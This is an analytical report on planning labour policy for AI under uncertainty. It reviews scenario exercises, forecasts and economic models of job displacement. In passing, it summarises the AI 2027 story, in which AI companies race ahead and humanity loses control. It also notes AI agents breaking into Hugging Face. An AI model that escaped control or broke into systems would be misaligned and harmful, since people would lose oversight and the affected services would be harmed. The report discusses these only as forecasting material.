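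Chermack and colleagues also describe how leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in 2006 in which private companies played a large part in human spaceflight, because many thought this unrealistic. The centre later formed alliances with industry, and private spacecraft have carried astronauts since 2020. Chermack and colleagues credit the rejected scenarios with starting the change. But one of the researchers had worked at NASA for over thirty years, and the centre might have changed anyway, because the agency was already starting to pay private companies to supply the space station.

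The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies of how scenarios had worked in practice and concluded that even well-made scenarios can fail if they are irrelevant to the decision, lack the support of the people who matter or are not part of the organisation's routine. Shell's history fits this. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, its scenarios had more effect once senior leaders felt ownership of them, but they became established only after Shell had trained its staff and redesigned its whole planning system.

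On this evidence, the methods can make people consider more futures and favour flexible plans, but nobody has shown that organisations that use them do better. The main reasons for the labour ministry to use them are the logic of the methods and their low cost. Its 27 runs needed only one formula, and a mistake in sizing the plan could cost far more than the analysis.

### How far the experience carries over to AI

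The cases differ from AI, and from one another, in how fast things change, how far back the records go, how much people trust the models and who is in charge.

| Case | Pace of change | Records | Models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Slow for refineries, sudden for prices | Decades of oil data | No trusted model of prices | One company |
| Colorado River | Decades | A century of measurements, plus tree rings | A river model that all the states use | A federal agency and seven states |
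| Dutch Delta Programme | Decades | More than a century of tide gauges | National water models | A national programme with its own budget |
| Climate scenarios | Decades | More than a century of temperatures | Accepted physics, disputed economics | No single body |
| AI and jobs | Months for software, years for laws | A few years | Rival economic models | Firms and many governments |

The largest difference between AI and these other fields is the pace of change. In the six years between reviews of the Dutch programme, a sea rising 5–10 millimetres a year would rise 3–6 centimetres, about a tenth of the barrier's allowance. The labour ministry's plan also lasts six years. If the length of software task that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, as METR measured from 2019 to 2025, it would grow by a factor of about 1,200 over those six years. Even with yearly reviews, it would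 more than triple from one review to the next.

The idea of a tipping point still applies, because the ministry can state how many people its plan can handle without predicting when that number will arrive. But the Dutch government can watch the sea and build later, which the ministry often can't do. Shell's position in 1973 was more like the ministry's. It knew roughly what might happen but not when, and oil prices then rose about fourfold within months. It seems to have helped that managers had already thought about what they would do.

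Some things that matter for AI are still slow, such as changing tax laws, training teachers and building power stations. Water planners' experience is more useful for these than for the software.

Short records make it harder to choose ranges. The Colorado analysts could use tree rings to estimate how bad droughts had been before anyone measured the river. The ministry has no such evidence about AI that can do most office work. It can study how long displaced factory workers took to find jobs, but those workers could often move into offices, which may not be possible this time. Its ranges will therefore rest more on conflicting opinions than on data. The ministry can cheaply start to improve its evidence by beginning now to collect the figures on first jobs that its hiring signpost needs.

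Sharing a trusted model of the river also helped the seven Colorado River states. They disagreed about who should give up water, but they did not have to argue about how the reservoirs worked. Economists have no agreed model for AI, so an official who dislikes one model's result can choose another. The ministry can best guard against this by running the rival models side by side and looking for actions that help in all of them, as the Colorado analysts did with different sources of river flows.

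Responsibility is probably the condition AI planners are least likely to meet. The Dutch programme can pay for what it decides. The labour ministry controls its own entry rule and courses, but the finance ministry controls taxes, and firms in other countries may decide how fast AI improves. The labour ministry is more like a single state on the Colorado River, which can save water but cannot refill the reservoir alone. Both do best to begin with actions that are worthwhile whatever others do. The ministry could, for example, draft the rule that would admit people who have never had a job. It needs nobody else's agreement until the draft goes to parliament.

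## Scenario exercises about AI and what they leave out

Most organisations that plan for an uncertain AI future use scenarios instead of running a model through thousands of futures. Some write one long story, others write four or five short ones, and some have officials act out a crisis. Before the labour ministry relies on such an exercise, it should ask how the organisers chose the futures, whether they say how likely those futures are, whether they test a plan against them, and whether they name signposts.

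### One detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI during 2027. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the first ending, the companies race ahead and humanity loses control. The team later wrote a more hopeful branch, from roughly the same premises, in which the companies slow down.

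Most scenario writers say they are not making predictions, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They add that neither of their endings is a recommendation. Their story is therefore closer to a very long point forecast than to a typical scenario. They also call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

There is still a good case for writing such a story. An author who has to say what happens next March must decide who has the computer chips, what the government knows and what the public thinks, and may find that these don't fit together. Dated claims can also turn out to be wrong, unlike vague ones. Kokotajlo had some success with an earlier attempt in August 2021, when he predicted US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Stories also reach people who probably wouldn't read charts of regret.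 The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

The main objection is that readers take the one path they are shown for the forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", in which they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 20%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. Two months after adding the note, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. The year in the scenario's title probably contributed to the confusion.

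Detail also makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If each of twenty developments has a 90% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all twenty is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Kokotajlo and colleagues know this and call the story one of many possible futures.

A bigger problem for the ministry is that both endings share the same fast start. Its plan also fails if AI displaces half of all jobs over twenty years and people take two years to find new ones. Neither ending covers a future that slow.

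### How the story has held up

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first year with actual events. For each measure, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the story's. For example, the story has AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was between a third and a half as fast as predicted.

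| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

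(The last two rows come from a second scoring by Lifland and colleagues in August.)

The overall pace of 65% depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for the length of software task that AI can complete is either 104% or 66%, depending on which curve one uses, because a graph published with the story contained an error.

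If real progress runs at a fraction $v$ of the predicted pace, an event that comes $m$ months after April 2025 in the story should come $m/v$ months after that date. The story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence starts in about January 2027, or 21 months in. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after $21/0.65 \approx 32$ months, in December 2027, and end in about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved both dates later again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

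This calculation assumes that events happen in the predicted order and only the pace is wrong. Changing the pace can't correct a prediction about Chinese policy that never comes true. The team's largest error in August was about how much AI would matter to the public, since the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

By August the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. One of the measures furthest behind was how much AI was speeding up AI research. In November Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's report on Anthropic that this speed-up was five months ahead of the story. The speed-up itself probably didn't change that much in less than three months. METR had seen internal data that the team hadn't, and even METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

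*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard, counted 53 predictions in April 2026 and rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. That is 51% of the total, 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and 87% without those nine and the 13 rated "emerging". Supporters and critics could therefore use the same scorecard to call the story very accurate or right only about half the time.

Even so, few other forecasts about AI are specific enough to argue over. The scores help the ministry judge how fast AI is improving, but are less useful for judging how long displaced workers will take to find jobs, since most of the measures concern AI's abilities, companies' finances and computing power.

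### Crisis games at RAND

RAND has officials and others act out their response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis for US security and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means for the country. Girven, who works on the games, says that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and that the players' hesitations are part of the data.

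In November 2026, Shenk and colleagues reported on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one for business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm safety nets.

That agreement is less informative than it looks, because the 26 games explored only two futures. Repeating a scenario shows how much the answers depend on who is playing. But the players never had to decide whether the crisis was plausible, and people told to imagine an economic crisis caused by AGI will naturally worry about jobs.

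Games are better than models at showing what people and institutions do. For example, the one month that the ministry's trigger allows for a decision is a guess. In a game, the ministry could give players its actual plan and tell them that layoffs are rare but its offices are full of graduates who have no layoff notices. If the players discover that changing the entry rule needs approval from three other ministries, one month is too short. The ministry could then put the longer delay into its model and see how many more of the 27 runs end in failure.

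A series of exercises as long as RAND's could also serve as an experiment. The organisers could give 13 groups a plan with triggers agreed in advance, give another 13 the same plan without them, and compare how long each group took to act.

### Sets of four or five futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) drew on a network of corporate strategy chiefs and combined two drivers, progress in AI and workers' readiness for it. These are close to two of the inputs in the ministry's formula, the share of jobs displaced and how quickly people find new work. If the displacement takes ten years, the four futures might look like this.

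| | People find work in 6 months | People find work in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of jobs displaced | Co-Pilot Economy: 0.5% out of work | Stalled Progress: 2% out of work |
| 50% of jobs displaced | Supercharged Progress: 2.5% out of work | Age of Displacement: 10% out of work |

(The names are the Forum's and the numbers are the ministry's.)

This is a better choice of drivers for the ministry than the size and speed of displacement, because it shows that the plan can survive very capable AI if people find work quickly. It doesn't show how close the other three futures are to failure. The ministry's formula does, because the plan fails once the share of jobs displaced exceeds

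$$E = 4\% \times T \times r.$$

With $T$ at ten years, that is 20% of jobs if searches last two years, 40% if they last one year and 80% if six months. The Forum's four corners leave out the futures between them, including one where 30% of jobs are displaced, searches last two years and the plan fails.

Scenario sets are not usually presented as a fair sample of possible futures. Snyder (2026), in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, offers business leaders several trajectories because recent signals, such as AI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, often point in different directions. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. It sensibly recommends testing policies against them,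 but a policy that works in four of the five does not therefore have an 80% chance of working.

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry on *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. Its five futures are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. GO-Science describes them as tools for testing policy, "not predictions", and wants all government departments to use them as a shared baseline.

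A shared set of scenarios stops the finance and labour ministries from unknowingly planning for incompatible futures, but it can also lead them to overlook the same possibilities. Five uncertainties with three settings each can combine in 243 ways, so five scenarios would cover about 2% of the combinations. If every department tests its plans against the same five, many plans could fail at once in a future outside them. Each department could reduce this risk by also searching for a sixth scenario in which its own plan fails.

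The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD says they draw on expert opinion and on its trial capability indicators, which rate AI against human abilities such as language and problem solving. These indicators could serve as signposts, since anyone can use the ratings to check which trajectory AI is following.

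A set of scenarios arranged by the speed of AI progress leaves out most of what economists and AI experts disagree about. In the 2050 forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, differences between scenarios accounted for only about 4% of the variance. Even if a ministry knew which OECD scenario it was in, it might not know whether 4% of the workforce would be out of work.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* came closer to testing plans, at a workshop on labour and economic policy. The organisers asked participants to work through two versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's trajectories, and wanted recommendations that would work in both. About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others came from unions or civil society. Two futures are a limited test, but they make it easy to spot a recommendation that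 fails in one of them.

The table compares these exercises with Robust Decision Making.

| Kind of exercise | How people choose the futures | Probability claimed | Plan tested | Signposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed story | The authors' best guess | Offered as the likeliest path | None | Dated predictions that no plan depends on |
| Crisis games | Designers pick a crisis | None | Players usually improvise one | The crisis itself |
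| Sets of four or five | Experts pick contrasting futures | None | Usually left to the reader | Capability measures, in some sets |
| Robust Decision Making | A computer samples wide ranges | None at first | Yes | The conditions in which the plan fails |

The exercises in the first three rows can still supply material for the fourth. A story can give modellers a mechanism that nobody has modelled, and a government's set of scenarios can help them decide how wide the ranges should be.

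### Attempts to bring exploratory modelling to AI

AI forecasters have wanted more useful forecasts for some time. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts, over several rounds, which questions and methods the field should focus on first. One of the top priorities was how to use forecasts to guide action. The experts thought statistical methods were the most promising and other methods were useful supplements, and the field has mostly developed in that direction since.

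Since 2023, people on online forums have proposed applying water and climate planners' methods to AI governance. One suggestion is to simulate governments, companies and users as separate decision-makers, run the simulation through tens of thousands of futures, and have an algorithm search for policies that do well on several measures. These proposals were only sketches. Lempert argued more generally in 2025 that experts advising rapidly changing societies should use several models, expect to learn, and work out robust policies with the people affected.

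A more practical proposal, made in 2026, was to build a free model of the main uncertainties in AI governance, such as a blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Policy organisations would adapt the model to test their own strategies, perhaps with help from a consultancy. The person who proposed this had found many scenarios and probability forecasts for AI, but no computational exploratory modelling.

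The Google DeepMind paper that recommends a negative income tax is one of two studies that come fairly close to exploratory modelling. It tests its policies against more than one future, which most AI scenario work doesn't do. But it orders those futures by how severe the disruption is, and the ministry's plan can fail in a mild disruption and succeed in a severe one, depending on how fast people find work.

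In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares an "Agent World", in which AI works autonomously, with a future in which it mainly assists people, and calculates what a country would lose by forgoing Agent World until 2045. To justify that choice, benefits outside the model, such as greater safety or a fairer distribution of income, would on average need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk.

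This result works like the break-even test for a hedge. Suppose a disaster caused by autonomous AI would cost 50 times annual GDP. Forgoing Agent World would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than $1.2/50$ to $2.8/50$, or about 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. People who disagree about the danger can use the same figures to see what they would have to believe to favour forgoing it. But the study compares two broad directions for the technology, and a government would still need to know which laws would achieve either one.

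As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that takes an AI policy through the whole sequence of building a varied ensemble, searching for the conditions in which the policy fails, and comparing it with alternatives. The parts exist. Economists have built models of how AI progress affects wages and unemployment, and the software for the search is free.

### Why few people have tried

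Researchers disagree about how AI affects the economy, so anyone who builds a model should expect half its audience to reject it. Exploratory modelling is meant for such disagreements and can run the rival models side by side, so the disagreement is a weak reason to avoid it. But it does make the work harder to publish and fund, because reviewers may ask for a validated model that nobody can supply.

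The speed of change is another obstacle. A river may change little during a water agency's two-year study, but a new generation of AI would arrive before a study of that length ended. Between August and November, one important measure went from far behind the timeline in *AI 2027* to five months ahead of it. This is less of a problem for small exploratory models, because an analyst can widen a range and rerun the ministry's 27 combinations in an afternoon.

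Secrecy is harder to get around. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not rule out that a company had done a much larger training run than any they knew of, and by August the team had too little data to grade their prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power. Analysts can use wide ranges for what they can't observe, but a signpost is useless if the companies know for months before anyone else that a threshold has been crossed. A government then has to require disclosure or start its slow preparations without a signal.

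Few people know both these methods and AI policy. Analysts who use the methods mostly work on water, climate and defence, while people in AI policy more often come from computer science, law or philosophy. A project would probably need someone who can build the model, someone who can run workshops with officials, and a client with time for both.

The lack of a client may matter most, because Robust Decision Making starts from a decision and much AI scenario work is for the general public, who have no plan to test. The labour ministry is in a better position than most because its plan includes a number.

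If many organisations shared one model, they might all copy the same mistake, and if the model were public, an AI company could use it to work out how its critics will respond. Both risks seem less serious than having no model, and building two or three rival models would reduce the risk of a shared mistake.

### Language models as builders

AI could ease the shortage of people. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a plain description of a planning problem into a working simulation. The language model first identifies the uncertainties, the possible actions, the objectives and how they relate. It then suggests how people with other interests might see the problem, combines the parts into one model, and writes it as code that the EMA Workbench can run. People check and correct its work at every step.

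Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two problems. In the first, a town chooses how much pollution to release into a lake each year, weighing economic gains against water quality. This is a standard test with public code, so the language model had probably seen a solution in training. In the second, harder problem, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market, which earlier studies had modelled in different ways. In both cases the program was acceptable after a few rounds of correction. Two invented problems are a small sample, and Pei and colleagues recommend language models as aids, not as planners. They also cite an experiment in which 76 students built conceptual models with AI help. The students found the AI quick and creative but complained about its accuracy.

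Newer language models are much better programmers, but checking their code still takes someone who understands the problem. Suppose the labour ministry asks for a program and the language model treats $r$ as the length of a job search instead of the rate at which people find work. The program would calculate $E \times r / T$ instead of $E/(T \times r)$. It would run without an error message, and the plan would still fail in nine of the 27 runs, but they would be the wrong nine. The ministry would conclude that its plan fails when people find work quickly. An official would notice this absurd result in a model with three inputs, but might miss it in one with thirty. The ministry should therefore work out a few cases by hand first and compare them with the program's results.

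Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, went further and replaced the experts with one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five specialists arguing about Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each. It then scored how far each state of each factor supports or hinders each state of every other factor, on a scale from −3 to +3. A human panel would need 63 hours to produce these 1,890 scores at two minutes each, which is why such panels usually use fewer factors.

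The scores filter out stories that contradict themselves. Write $s_{ij}(l)$ for the score that factor $i$, in the state it has in the story, gives to state $l$ of factor $j$. Adding up the scores from all the other factors gives that state's total support:

$$S_j(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}(l).$$

A story is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support. For example, suppose fast displacement gives +2 to long job searches and −2 to short ones, while cheap retraining gives −1 to long searches and +1 to short ones. With both present, long searches total +1 and short ones −1. A story with fast displacement, cheap retraining and short searches is therefore inconsistent, and the method drops it.

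With 15 factors there are $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, possible scenarios, so the filter saves a lot of work. It also removes any future that the experts' scores rule out, and a plan may fail in one of those futures. Ross and Ross partly guard against this by adding random noise to the scores, with more noise where the panel was less confident and more again in later years. Unlike most human panels, this one left a full transcript of its discussion, over 250,000 words, so anyone can look up why it chose a score.

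However, the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. If five independent experts are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the five voices come from one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however long the debate runs. Using several companies' models, which Ross and Ross mention as an option, would help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

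The study shows that the procedure can run from start to finish without human experts. To check the scores, researchers could give a few hundred of the same questions to energy specialists and count how often they give the opposite answer. For AI policy, the ministry could start with a task where mistakes do little harm, such as asking several language models for events that would overturn each assumption on its list. An official can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, and a good one, like the graduates who have no layoff notice, could change the plan.

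## What economists add

The labour ministry's formula starts from three numbers: how many jobs AI displaces, how long this takes and how quickly people find new work. Forecasts of AI capabilities don't provide any of these numbers. Economists model the other factors that affect whether a capable AI system displaces a worker: the system's price, how customers respond when products get cheaper, what work is left for people, and how fast investors can pay for the computers.

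Customers' behaviour alone can reverse the answer. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work of drawing up a contract, so that each lawyer can produce ten times as many and the price falls to a tenth. The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, $\eta$, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales grow by a factor of $10^\eta$ while each lawyer handles ten times as many contracts, so the number of lawyers changes by a factor of

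$$\frac{10^\eta}{10} = 10^{\eta - 1}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.5, about a third of the lawyers keep their jobs. If it is 1.5, there is work for three times as many. A forecast of AI's legal skills would be the same in both cases.

### Why tasks that stay hard can hold back growth

Most products need several kinds of work. Even if AI designs houses a hundred times faster, builders still have to pour the concrete. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. In this example, the elasticity is low.

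Suppose AI can do tasks that account for half of all spending, and it produces $x$ times as much of them as before. People produce $z$ times as much of the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output compared with the start is

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/x + 0.5/z}.$$

| AI's output of its tasks | Total output if displaced workers stay idle ($z = 1$) | Total output if they all move to the other tasks ($z = 2$) |
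|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |

Making AI ten times better, from 10 to 100, adds less than a fifth to output in either column, while finding work for the displaced people roughly doubles output. So in this economy, the ministry's retraining courses could matter more for growth than the next generation of AI.

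Falling prices explain why so much extra work adds so little. When AI does half the tasks and produces 100 times as much of them, while displaced workers stay idle, those tasks become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 50% to about 1%, and the rest goes to work that is still scarce.

The speed of the change matters too. Output that doubles over 20 years grows by about 3.5% a year, a rate that rich countries have had before. If it doubles in five years, it grows by about 15% a year, a rate no rich country has had.

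### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* combines these elements for the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what people believe about AI's effects, though the paper says its views aren't necessarily the company's. Korinek and Jones, the paper's first two authors, are well-known economists who study growth and AI.

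The model goes from capability to jobs in five steps:

1. Multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect ($m$) by the share of the time that people actually use it for them ($d$). This gives the share of work that AI does.
2. Multiply that by the cost saving on each piece of work ($a$, in logarithms) and by 0.6, because wages are 60% of income. This gives the rise in productivity.
3. Add investment. Higher returns attract money into data centres and other capital, which raises GDP further.
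4. Divide the income. If AI only helps a worker, the pay for the task stays with workers. If AI does the task alone, the whole payment moves to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. New tasks for people win some of it back.
5. Follow the displaced workers. People in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62% of employment) have to look for other work, and those who lose jobs spend time unemployed.

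In the middle one of the paper's three scenarios, the productivity gain by 2030 is roughly

$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 3\%.$$

GDP rises by 8.3%, mainly because the stock of capital ends up 13.8% larger.

Korinek and colleagues base the starting values on data. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and did a tenth of the work on those tasks, which is 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and the tenth comes from a Census Bureau survey of firms. The normal rates at which people lose jobs, find new ones and change occupations come from official labour statistics. But the values for 2030 are assumptions, so a planner can learn much more from the calibration about where the scenarios start than about where they end.

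| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work that AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
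| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the US grows faster than it did at the height of the dot-com boom, yet unemployment is less than one percentage point above normal. The ministry's plan has room for 4% of the workforce, which would be more than enough. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is about eight points above normal, twice what the plan can hold. The officials who want to double the plan are therefore, in effect, preparing for something close to the extreme scenario.

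In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and owners of capital get nearly all of the extra GDP. The ministry's payroll tax would therefore raise about the same amount while far more people needed help. The government could keep cognitive workers' total income from falling with transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. These transfers would use just over a third of the extra GDP.

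### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation.

The typical respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. Respondents disagree widely. 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% think it never will. About 30% think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% think it will at least halve the time they take.

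The researchers then ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. The results show what these people's beliefs would imply if the model were right, which few of them could have worked out for themselves. They are not evidence that the scenario is likely, because most of these people have no special knowledge of AI or economics.

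### Changing the assumptions

Korinek and colleagues test two of the model's assumptions that have little to do with AI. One is how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. It is 9.2% lower than without AI if capital is much harder to add, and 30.1% higher if capital is available without limit at the old price. Whether the average worker gains or loses from very capable AI can therefore depend on how quickly investors supply capital.

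The other is how fast cognitive wages fall when employers need fewer cognitive workers. The table shows the extreme scenario again.

| How much of the gap wages close each year | Cognitive wages compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Half (the paper's main assumption) | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 15.2% |

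AI's abilities are the same in every row, but the results for the ministry's plan depend on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjust slowly, the plan is too small. If they fall at once, unemployment is lower than it would be without AI. The plan would then have unfilled places while more than half the workforce took an enormous pay cut, because the plan requires a layoff notice and so can't help people who still have jobs.

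Economists disagree about which row is right. Karger and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% fall in employment, relative to others, among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Wages in those jobs rose, which suggests that pay adjusts slowly. But the earnings of the most exposed US graduates also fell by 13%, which suggests that pay adjusts faster for new recruits. The ministry should therefore plan for a wide range of outcomes.

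Korinek and colleagues got their most uncomfortable result by combining AI from the substantial scenario with the extreme scenario's effects on jobs, and making capital hard to add. GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. Compensation is therefore much harder to afford than in the extreme scenario, although AI is less powerful. This result appears only in a footnote.

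### From three scenarios to an ensemble

The footnote's case is easy to miss because the three main scenarios change almost everything together. In them, more capable AI always comes with fewer new tasks for people and more difficulty moving between occupations, but the real economy could combine these differently.

An exploratory analysis would vary the inputs separately. The ministry could give each of eight inputs a range: the share of work AI does, the saving on that work, the share done without people, the number of new tasks, how hard it is to change occupation, how quickly employers advertise jobs in growing occupations, how easily capital expands and how quickly wages adjust. Running every combination of three values for each input would take $3^8 = 6{,}561$ runs. The plan fails in any run where AI adds more than four percentage points to the unemployment rate, and the ministry could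 then use scenario discovery to look for what the failures have in common.

The survey partly follows the exploratory approach, because its 3,259 runs form an ensemble. But the researchers held four inputs fixed in every run, including the speed at which wages adjust, and they reported the middle of the results rather than the conditions that would produce a bad one.

The ministry would also need to vary the model's structure. The paper uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and reports that other estimates range from below one to above one. The choice has a large effect on the results when AI is very productive. In the two-part economy above, with displaced workers idle, a hundredfold increase in AI's output doubles total output if the elasticity is 0.5 and raises it thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2.

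Other rival versions could include what the paper leaves out, such as capable robots, or laid-off workers whose reduced spending puts other people out of work. The economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about more than the numbers. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model. Finally, the analysis would need policies to compare, perhaps from the eleven that Jacobs and Imas assessed.

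The model is also useful for choosing signposts. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios' economic results comes after 2027, but their adoption curves already differ by the start of 2028. They imply that AI would then be doing about 2% of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. A good survey of how much work people hand to AI should therefore give the ministry an earlier signal than unemployment, which a recession could also raise.

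### Large advances, modest growth

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The best source of probabilities is still the survey by Karger and colleagues, which covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists included specialists in AI, specialists in technological change and some Nobel laureates.

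The economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The other groups' probabilities were similar. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the probability of slow progress was 38% among the AI experts, 45% among the superforecasters and 41% among the public.

Even in the slow scenario for 2030, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day, as cheaply and reliably as people do. Leading models already often finish tasks that long, so in software, at least, AI may reach that level several years early.

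The economists' forecasts of the economy are much less dramatic.

| Forecast for 2050 | Official projections | Economists, all things considered | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | Their 80% range if it is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Labour force participation | 62.2% | 58% | 55% | 45.5% to 61% |

They attribute about half of the fall in participation under rapid progress, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population.

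Doubt about rapid AI progress can't explain why economists forecast modest growth. Their median forecast is only 3.5% even in the survey's rapid scenario. That is less than a quarter of the growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, although the survey's scenario includes capable robots and the Institute's doesn't.

Much of the gap may come from adoption, since the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. In the Institute's extreme scenario, people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect. If they used it for only 10%, as in mid-2026, the productivity gain by 2030 would be

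$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 2.4\% \quad \text{instead of} \quad 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 14.4\%.$$

So somebody can consistently expect astonishing AI and an ordinary economy. The economists' written reasons point the same way. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and people remain a bottleneck in many industries. Some respondents added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. (What slows adoption inside a firm is a matter for organisational researchers.)

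Published estimates differ even more than the survey answers. Karger and colleagues sort them into three schools. The most sceptical includes Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A middle group expects roughly 0.25 to 1.3 points. The third expects "explosive" growth if AI can replace people in both production and research.

### When AI speeds up research

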